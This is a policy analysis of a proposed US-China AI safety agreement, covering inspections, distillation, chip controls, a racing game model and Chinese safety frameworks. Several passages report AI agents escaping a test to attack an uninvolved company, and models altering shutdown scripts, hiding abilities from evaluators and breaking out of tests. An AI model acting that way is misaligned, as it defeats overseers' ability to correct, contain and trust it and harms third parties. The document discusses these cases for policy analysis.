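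China already has other ways to obtain secrets. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House select committee in June that Beijing combines cyber espionage and human intelligence with academic collaboration and commercial investment. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier 2026) also quotes the civil rights advocate John Yang, who wanted "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Yang was objecting to broad measures against Chinese companies and people of Chinese descent, but supporters of a treaty could similarly argue that the government can protect particular secrets without forbidding all scientific contact.

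The Liccardo-Kiley bill's limits on disclosure would keep training code and weights out of the talks, but a spy could still use the meetings to identify engineers worth recruiting.

These limits could also hinder inspections. A Chinese inspector bound by them in an American laboratory might not be able to examine the records that would prove compliance. If Washington relaxed the limits so that American inspectors could see the equivalent Chinese records, it would probably have to accept the risk of giving Chinese inspectors the same access. The United States would have more to lose from an equal exchange because its companies are ahead.

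American companies are likely to resist such an exchange. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese research institute access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. So a treaty that relied on companies to volunteer would probably fail.

### Distillation and the dispute over copying

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer copy some of that model's abilities without seeing its code or weights. American companies usually forbid customers from doing this. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers. *US warns China stealing AI secrets* reports that lawmakers at the June hearing raised a suspected campaign by Alibaba against Anthropic.

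A safety test would give a rival much less material than it could collect by questioning the model through thousands of accounts. Testers might ask a model 5,000 questions, while a group sending 100 questions a day from each of 5,000 accounts would collect 15 million answers in a month, or 3,000 times as many. The test answers could still be more sensitive because they would show what the model does without its safeguards, which is another reason to exchange only the scores.

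Distillation already happens without an agreement, so refusing to negotiate would not stop it. Distillation also gives the United States a reason to want Chinese models tested, because a copied model may acquire the original's abilities without learning to refuse dangerous requests, depending on which answers its developer collected.

Khanna and Moolenaar draw different conclusions from the copying. Virasoro Virtual reports that Khanna is confident the United States will set safety standards, partly because he thinks many Chinese models derive from American ones. Moolenaar wants to restrict China's access. He is an original cosponsor of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a government process for deterring Chinese theft of AI models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in April as part of a package on export controls. It remains unclear how much of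 China's progress comes from copying, and much of the public evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused developers.

A pause could also reduce the American lead by less than the earlier calculation suggests, because a Chinese developer that relies heavily on distillation would have fewer new abilities to copy once American companies stopped. But it could still use models already on sale, and engineers who had learned to make their own improvements could continue to do so.

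Chinese models are spreading among American companies. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint investigation on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says that their committees examined the use of Chinese open-weight models in American consumer products and whether developers had built those models through unauthorised distillation. They also asked whether American policy gave companies a good alternative to these cheap, capable models. Stronger American competitors could reduce this dependence without a treaty, but they would not make the Chinese models any safer.

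### Whether to bargain over chips

Access to advanced chips may be the most useful thing Washington could offer Beijing, but some opponents of a deal do not want to offer it on any terms. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that America's task was largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". According to The Decoder, the paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would equal 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that forecast is right, the American advantage will grow, and the United States has little reason to trade it away now. However, the comparison understates the computing power available to China, because Chinese developers have also bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

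Moolenaar wants tighter controls and has shown little interest in bargaining. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that he opposed selling Nvidia's less powerful H20 chip to China in 2025. Nvidia and Trump administration officials argued that selling chips there would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's. On 2 December 2026, Moolenaar called on Congress to pass a law against chip smuggling by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Showed 'Disregard' for National Security, Endangered US AI Lead*. Lawmakers had just questioned Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November, about suspicions that chips had reached China through a customer, Megaspeed. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

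#### The rules of 16 November

The Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

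A cluster of 750 H100s is enough for serious research but not for training a frontier model quickly. If each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity, they would take just over two years to do the estimated computing behind GPT-4. A company could try renting fewer chips at each of several sites, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the threshold also covers linked data centres that share computing resources. Connecting the sites for one training run would bring them under the rule.

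Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need licences too, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to divert chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. The department expected the rules to take effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies would then have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

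The rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department had previously said its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had urged Congress to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale also sees evidence of a split within the government, because the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

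#### Tightening controls while negotiating

Many supporters of talks, including Cantwell, also want tighter controls. Schumer pressed Trump for tighter controls in September. Amodei supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and eventual coordination with China. He wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have time to slow down safely.

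Beijing may be reluctant to accept this combination. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Tighter controls make that suspicion more plausible. Yet Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department issued its rules. Beijing will evidently keep talking while Washington restricts its access to chips, but it has not yet accepted inspections under those conditions.

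#### Offering chips for inspections

Washington could instead allow more chip sales in return for inspections. The Chinese delegation sought relief from export controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, but none of the main proposals in Congress offers it. Under one version, the United States would license a fixed number of chips for a named Chinese data centre. Inspectors could then visit it, and Washington would stop further sales if China refused them entry. Because the United States could not take back delivered chips, it would have a strong reason to sell them in small batches.

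Recent sales suggest that China might not give much in return for access to the H200 alone. Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the chip as China tried to build its own supply, The Straits Times reported, but he gave no figures. Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad, in which case the November rules could increase demand for the H200. If orders are low mainly because Beijing wants to stop depending on American suppliers, it would probably ask for more advanced chips or help with chipmaking, which opponents are least willing to give.

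The administration can still make such an offer. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the Commerce Department will review licence applications for foreign data centres case by case, so it could approve more applications if China accepted inspections. If Congress wrote strict limits into law, a president would have less freedom to make that trade, but China would also have less reason to wait for the next president to relax the limits.

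## Would an agreement reduce the risk of catastrophe?

An agreement with China is worth its costs only if it would make a catastrophe less likely. Its supporters argue that it would, in four steps:

1. Competition gives developers less time to test and secure their models.
2. Less testing makes a disaster more likely.
3. A disaster that starts in one country would also harm the other.
4. A rule that binds both countries would remove much of the reason to hurry.

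The best-supported step in the argument is that harm would cross borders. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in their test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but a botnet of that size would include computers in both the United States and China.

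### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

The main evidence that competition affects safety comes from people inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the industry, reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause, and Fortune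 (2026) called their wording careful and slightly vague.

Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The same month, Amodei published a three-step plan for slowing down AI progress. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, giving outside evaluators the access of an employee. The second step, limiting the pace of progress within democracies, would require companies to coordinate, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. The third step, coordination with China, is a matter for governments.

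These people know the industry well, but they also have a stake in how it is regulated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He also points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic.

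The cost of safeguards is more concrete evidence that competition makes caution expensive. In mid-2025 Anthropic began running filters that block answers about biological weapons. In some models, the filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). A competitor without them could charge less or keep the difference. Companies can still choose caution, though. Anthropic runs the filters voluntarily, and OpenAI paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face incident.

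Much of the pressure to move quickly also comes from other American companies. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, says the two leading developers need no permission to slow down. Even if they cannot trust each other to do so, Congress could require both to slow down without involving Beijing.

The importance of China's cooperation depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. If a few more months of safety work would be enough, the United States could probably slow down for that long and still be ahead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead is much shorter than that.

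### What extra time would buy

Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. Current models can do both, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and test ways to prevent them. But he also says researchers "still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This is a good reason to want more time, but nobody has measured how much an extra month of testing reduces the chance of disaster.

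A weak limit might buy very little time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimated how much three measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| A 60-to-90-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months |
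| A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks |
| A single six-week delay in training a new model, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days |

The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer pause than any of these measures would provide. Still, the last row illustrates how, if a treaty stops large training runs but lets research continue, companies can use the time to prepare a better run.

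It is also unclear how fast AI would improve without a limit. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much such automation would speed up AI development (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

### A race between two countries

An example with invented numbers shows when a mutual rule would remove the reason to race. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. Before counting losses from a disaster, each gains 5 if both make the same choice. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent if both hold back, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both do. Each country loses *L* in a disaster, whoever caused it.

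The expected result for the United States is its gain minus *L* times the chance of a disaster. China's results are the same with the names reversed.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains itself | 5 − 0.02*L* | 0 − 0.15*L* |
| The United States races | 10 − 0.15*L* | 5 − 0.20*L* |

If China restrains itself, the United States does better by racing when 10 − 0.15*L* is greater than 5 − 0.02*L*, which means that *L* is below about 38. If China races, the United States does better by racing too when 5 − 0.20*L* is greater than −0.15*L*, or when *L* is below 100. This gives three possibilities:

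- When *L* is below about 38, each country races whatever it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
- When *L* is between about 38 and 100, each country restrains itself only if it is confident enough that the other will.
- When *L* is above 100, each country restrains itself even if the other races.

Verification matters most in the middle range, because there a country that wants to hold back may race only because it doubts its rival. If *q* is the chance that China restrains itself, the United States should do the same when

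*q* > (5 − 0.05*L*) / (0.08*L*)

The United States would have to be at least 94 percent sure of China's restraint at *L* = 40, 42 percent sure at *L* = 60, and 16 percent sure at *L* = 80. Inspectors who raised American confidence from 30 to 60 percent would therefore change the decision only at *L* = 60.

If *L* is below 38, the United States would do better by racing than by showing restraint, even with proof that China was complying. At *L* = 30, a country expects 5.5 if it cheats on a restrained rival and 4.4 if it shows restraint too, so an agreement would also need a penalty that lowers a cheater's expected outcome by more than 1.1.

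Above 100, the countries need no agreement. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) comes close to this view. It proposes that the two governments exchange safety methods and then act in parallel, with neither adopting a precaution only because the other had promised to. That works for precautions each country would want anyway, but it is less likely to work for a pause, which puts a country at a disadvantage if it pauses alone.

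### How the example could mislead

*L* is the harm governments believe a disaster would cause, and the two governments may disagree about it. The example also treats each country as one decision-maker that chooses once. In practice, companies make many of the decisions, and governments can watch what happens and change course.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses 15 percent for the risk of racing. Roussel and colleagues did not measure this figure. They considered it a reasonable estimate given surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as permanent loss of control. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence.

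Their model has the same three possibilities and a fourth, which arises because one country can start ahead. The leader may pause because it fears a disaster, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Verification would not solve that problem, because the leader could already see its rival racing. The country behind would stop racing only if it became more afraid of a disaster or less hopeful of winning.

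The size of the prize for winning also affects whether countries race. If a lone racer gained 15 instead of 10 in the example, each country would race regardless of what the other did until *L* reached about 77. Leaders who describe AI as a contest with one winner make an agreement harder to reach, whether or not they are right. In September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Common Dreams reported.

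A country may also believe that it is the more careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the extra reason to race that this belief creates the "saviour premium":

premium = *D* × (*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

Here *D* is the damage from a disaster, and the two values of *π* are the chances that a country's own AI and its rival's AI would be safe. The premium grows with the damage, so a government that fears a disaster more may race harder to keep its rival from building the AI first. Suppose Americans think the risk is 10 percent if only the United States races but 20 percent if only China does. If China raced, the United States would then race too, no matter how large *L* was. Shared tests could help even without a limit on development, because they might show that the two countries' models posed about the same risk.

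### The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Roussel and colleagues credit them as the first to formalise the race to the bottom in developing superintelligence.

In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a given skill and chooses a level of safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The chance that its AI is safe equals the level of safety it chose. A team does best by winning safely, and how much it minds a rival's safe victory depends on how hostile the teams are.

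Greater hostility between teams competing to develop AI makes them take fewer precautions, and having more teams can also increase the danger. These effects are strongest when cutting corners matters more than skill for winning. This supports the case for an agreement, because it might reduce the hostility.

In the model, however, danger can also rise as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that dropping a few precautions would put it ahead, and the leader has reason to respond. Talks that revealed how close the Chinese and American laboratories were, without limiting either, could therefore make the race more dangerous. Inspectors would do less harm if they reported whether a laboratory had followed the rules without disclosing how capable its best AI system was.

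### Which dangers a two-country agreement would reduce

#### Loss of control

An agreement could reduce the risk of an AI system escaping human control more than it could reduce other catastrophic risks. Few organisations have the computing power and staff to build a system that might escape, and most of them are in the United States or China. Both governments also have a reason to prevent this, because a system they cannot control is of no use to them.

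To reduce the risk, an agreement would have to cover the models companies keep internal as well as the products they release, and last long enough for researchers to learn how to control more capable systems. If it expired before then, it would only postpone the danger.

#### Biological weapons

The main worry is that a small group or a single person could use AI to make a biological weapon. Amodei wrote in January that AI could end up "essentially making everyone a Ph.D. virologist". The New Indian Express reports that both governments want to prevent this, and that Amodei puts a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons at the bottom of his ladder of possible agreements with China, below a full pause.

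If both countries required filters like Anthropic's, a company would not lose customers to a cheaper rival that had none. But the protection would cover only models that companies keep on their own computers, and a determined user needs only one model without filters. Amodei also wants governments to invest in faster vaccine development and better protective equipment. Those measures would help against pathogens from any source, and neither requires China's consent.

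#### Cyberattacks

An agreement would help least against attacks that a government orders, because both governments want offensive cyber tools.

An agreement could do more about attacks that AI agents launch without orders, which no government wants. Common rules could require developers to isolate agents better during tests, monitor them constantly and be able to shut them down quickly. But American rules alone might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because both the developer and the victim were American.

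Cooperation on defence could be more useful than a limit. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to help organisations repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. They accept that Chinese access to such a model is now "politically radioactive" in the United States. But attackers can hijack unrepaired computers in China and use them against American targets. The two governments could exchange information about particular flaws without sharing the model that found them, though each might prefer to keep the most useful flaws secret so its own spies can exploit them.

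#### Military accidents

An autonomous weapon might fire at the wrong target, or a warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack. Tests of commercial models would do little to prevent these errors, so the two countries would need separate military rules, for example on how much time commanders have to check an AI's recommendations.

Such rules could ease a competitive pressure. A commander who expects the enemy's machines to fire within seconds has a reason to let his own do the same. If each side believed that the other kept people in charge, both could wait with less risk. MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons changed what either side did. They think each government had its own reasons for keeping people in control, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement may still have been mildly reassuring, but it did not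 cover conventional weapons, where armed forces have more to gain from speed.

### Models and people outside the agreement

#### Open-weight models

An agreement can stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. MacCarthy and Schonander say that keeping open-weight models secure and aligned is an unsolved technical problem.

They think pressing Beijing to restrict open-weight models would be a mistake. Almost all of China's models are open, and its government would see the pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. Washington has no restrictions of its own, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Even Anthropic, which wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison.

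Exempting open-weight models from the agreement would avoid a fight that could end the talks, but it would leave out the models that matter most for biological weapons. A narrower rule would let companies keep publishing most models and require them to withhold only those that fail an agreed biological or cyber test. The rule would need to start before any open-weight model reached the test's threshold, because a single release would defeat it.

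Rules that restrict only American models could make matters worse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them. In August a group of senators complained that such unpredictable decisions encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A rule that applied to both countries would avoid pushing customers from one country's models to the other's.

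#### Other countries

A U.S.-China agreement could cover most frontier AI development today, but the two countries' share will probably fall as training becomes cheaper. A company in a third country could then build a model that American and Chinese companies had agreed not to build, and might also hire those companies' researchers.

Other countries may see the agreement as an attempt to keep them behind. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, notes that every measure for slowing China in Amodei's essay would also slow countries such as India. Washington and Beijing would have to offer these countries something, such as access to safe models or a role in setting the rules.

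Other countries could start by working through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments launched in November 2024 to share research and testing methods. China was not a member. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on similar guidelines and on verification. That work would prepare other countries to join a U.S.-China agreement later, but it would not bind them in the meantime.

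#### Criminals and terrorists

An agreement could hinder criminals only through the companies whose models they use. Both governments could require developers to identify customers who want access to dangerous abilities, watch for suspicious requests and protect model weights from theft. These rules would make misuse harder for criminals who depend on a company's service, but would not affect those who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

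### Whether a weak standard would be worse than none

A low standard could make people feel safer than they are. The two governments would probably settle on tests that every major developer could pass, and companies might then treat a pass as proof that a model was safe. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) calls even the best practice at Anthropic "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a treaty that brought every company up to Anthropic's level would still leave a large risk.

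A weak standard increases the danger only if it leads people to give up other precautions. In the earlier example, suppose a poor agreement reduced the chance of a disaster from 20 percent to only 18 percent. Both countries would still be slightly better off. But if they thought the chance had fallen to 2 percent, a company might cut its own tests, for instance, or Congress might drop a stricter law, and the danger could rise.

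Negotiators could make this less likely by stating what each test does not measure and setting dates for making the tests harder. They could also describe the standard as a minimum, so that either country could still require more.

### Whether talks would delay American rules

Another objection is that companies and legislators would use the talks as a reason to put off domestic rules. A company could argue that Congress should not require an audit while diplomats were still deciding what the audit should cover. The talks could continue for years without producing a standard.

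The senators who wrote to Trump in September answered that Congress and the companies should keep working on domestic safeguards while the governments negotiate. Amodei takes a similar view. He says his three steps need not happen strictly in order, and his second essay sets out principles for an American law that do not depend on China. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express.

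Their answer is convincing about what Congress should do, but Congress may not do it. The Trump administration resists binding rules whether or not it is talking to China, so the talks are not the main cause of delay today. They could become a more important cause under a president willing to regulate. Congress could guard against this by passing a law that takes effect on a fixed date and lets regulators replace its tests with shared ones if the two governments later agree on them.

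## Would China keep an agreement?

Few supporters of an agreement claim that China is trustworthy. They expect Beijing to keep its promises because it fears some of the same dangers, already regulates AI and would suffer from a disaster too. Khanna makes this argument more often than any other legislator. Chinese officials have said much in 2026 to suggest that they share these fears, but they want different remedies. China has kept some kinds of promise much better than others, as its record on hacking, trade and the ozone layer shows.

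### The Party's fear of losing control

Khanna told NBC in September that "China doesn't want to lose control over AI models either," IANS reported. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no army, company or religious movement in China can challenge it, and an AI system that ignored orders would be a new kind of challenge.

The best evidence for Khanna's view is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September in the magazine of China's internet regulator. One U.S. official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's blunt assessment matched what Xi's government thinks in private.

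But Chen is mainly afraid of people who use AI against the Party. Quoted in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warns that hostile forces use generated text, video and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply. He calls this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, includes Chan's example of a fake announcement by Xi that spreads quickly and causes chaos. Chen also worries about foreign spies who collect data with AI, Chinese users who enter secrets into foreign chatbots, and cyberattacks. He names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats.

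A powerful Chinese model that always obeyed the Party would ease nearly all of these fears, so they are as much a reason to build better AI as to limit it. Chen calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as its main driving force and security as a baseline requirement (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He wants a national platform to monitor AI risks, faster legislation, and more research on chips and software, all of which China could do without an American partner.

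Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that Beijing views AI safety in terms of rivalry. He thinks Beijing will never trade political security or control over data for an international safety agreement. Inspections could require such a trade, because a foreign inspector who examined a Chinese model's training data might learn what the Party had ordered the developer to remove.

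### The argument that a closed society has more to lose

Khanna also told NBC that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to China because it is "a much more closed society". Unlike a democratic government, the Party depends on controlling what its citizens read, so it might not survive losing that control. A closed system may also find out about a failure too late, because officials hide bad news from their superiors, as local officials in Wuhan did in the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak.

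However, a closed society also has stronger tools for containing a dangerous system. Beijing can order a company to shut down a data centre overnight or cut off parts of the internet, and no court would stop it. Chinese leaders may therefore think they can take risks that a democracy cannot.

Khanna's argument also depends on how soon Beijing expects runaway AI self-improvement. Chinese policymakers seem to share their companies' view that it is far off, which Chan attributes partly to the companies' limited computing power. Khanna could therefore be right about the danger to China but wrong about how its leaders will respond. He has asked for an intelligence assessment of Xi's understanding of the risks, which suggests that he does not consider the question settled.

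Other legislators have said little about why Beijing would let inspectors in. Senator Lankford came closest to giving a reason when he mentioned "threats on their culture" in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*. His remark is closer to Chen's worries than Khanna's argument about self-improvement is, but it gives China a reason to talk rather than to accept inspections.

### How official concern about loss of control has grown

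The Chinese state worries about AI that nobody controls, and its concerns have become more specific each year. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

Version 1.0, from September 2024, treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the committee could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

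Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before doing these things. It also made preventing loss of control one of the principles of Chinese AI governance. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the internet regulator's website. He said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

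Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article. State research institutes and companies helped TC260 draft it under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes things that models have reportedly done, including altering a shutdown script to keep working, hiding abilities from evaluators, and breaking out of a test to attack a real system. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face incident, though TC260 names no company. The framework also says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and it calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

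American supporters of a treaty could endorse most of these passages, but the same document calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It also lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut China off from chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, notes that the list also includes ideological security and "cognitive warfare". The two governments could therefore agree to reduce "AI safety risks" but mean quite different things by the term.

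### Political content and catastrophic risk

China already tests and registers many AI services, and some supporters see this as a foundation for common rules. Most new public-facing models must pass a series of tests before release, according to Chan, but these tests mostly cover political and social risks.

A technical standard that TC260 issued in February 2024 told developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as undermining socialist values, discrimination and violation of commercial secrets. The 31 risks did not include helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Testers would put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, which passed if 90 percent of its answers were acceptable. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but one complete answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.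 A national standard replaced this standard in November 2025.

Chinese rules aimed at more dangerous behaviour are newer and mostly weaker. The table compares the main ones.

| Measure | What it asks for | Main concern | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) | Security assessments and registration for some public services; inspection of training data and algorithms | Political and social harm | Binding on companies that serve the public |
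| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour; users keep the final decision | Agents that act outside their instructions | Government policy; a mandatory standard is still in draft |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Safety checks during training, among much else | Everything from ideology to loss of control | Guidance |
| Guides to the secure use and development of agents (July and September 2026) | Security practices for people who build or run agents | Security failures in agents | Guidance; the September guide was a draft for public comment |

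Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that China's planned mandatory standard on AI agents would be the first of its kind in the world. If Beijing adopts it, China would have binding rules on one of the dangers that worry American legislators, even without a treaty.

The rules also have a large gap. Most of the binding duties apply only once a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, as Zhao explains in The Indian Express. Publishing a model's weights may not count as a service, so the rules may not cover the models that spread most easily. They might not cover a prototype that a company keeps for its own use either.

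Still, Beijing has shown that it can make its companies wait. Chinese developers held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, and released several major products once the rules took effect that August. Those companies were already behind OpenAI, so waiting did not mean giving up a lead, and the purpose of the rules was to control what chatbots said. Beijing could probably enforce a limit on its own developers, at least the large ones, but it is much less certain that it would want to.

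### What Chinese safety researchers have found

Supporters also find the work of China's researchers encouraging. Singer argues that talks have a better chance than in 2024, partly because Shanghai AI Lab now tests for extreme risks.

The state-supported lab described its methods in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Its researchers tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, they set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is unacceptable.

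None of the tested models crossed a red line, but the tests could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line on biological and chemical weapons. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the results are a poor guide to the danger today. The method matters more for an agreement, because American companies also use thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Experts from the two countries would not have to start by explaining the concept of a dangerous capability to each other.

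Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks", although they rank and describe those risks differently. His group found that China's monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

The companies have been slower. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with even one model in the past year. In May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks by February 2025. Zhipu missed the deadline, as did several companies from other countries.

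Chinese scientists could help design tests and explain American concerns to their own government, but they do not decide whether a company must act on the results. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, can report that a model has crossed a red line but has no power to stop its release.

### Whether shared infrastructure would restrain Beijing

Khanna argues that if an AI-driven attack shut down American ports, banks or power grids, Chinese exporters would lose customers, and that an attack on Chinese factories would soon leave American companies without parts.

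China also has to worry about its own weaknesses. CBS News reported that a team of American researchers used AI in September to expose a flaw in WeChat, which more than 800 million people in China use for messages, payments and much else. Chen wrote that AI has made such flaws cheaper to find and poses serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

This gives Beijing a good reason to prevent attacks by criminals and by AI agents that nobody ordered to attack, but a much weaker reason to give up its own attacks. In February 2024, U.S. agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis or war. China denied it. If the agencies are right, Beijing was willing to accept the economic damage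 of such an attack in order to have the option ready, even though it hoped never to use it.

China would have more reason to obey a rule on containing AI agents during tests than a rule against building models that can hack. A containment rule would protect both countries' economies without requiring either government to give up a weapon.

### Beijing's position in its own terms

Chinese officials say they want AI to develop quickly and safely, under human control, with rules that all countries help to write. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, urged countries in July to keep AI under human control, and repeated that appeal to Trump in Shenzhen.

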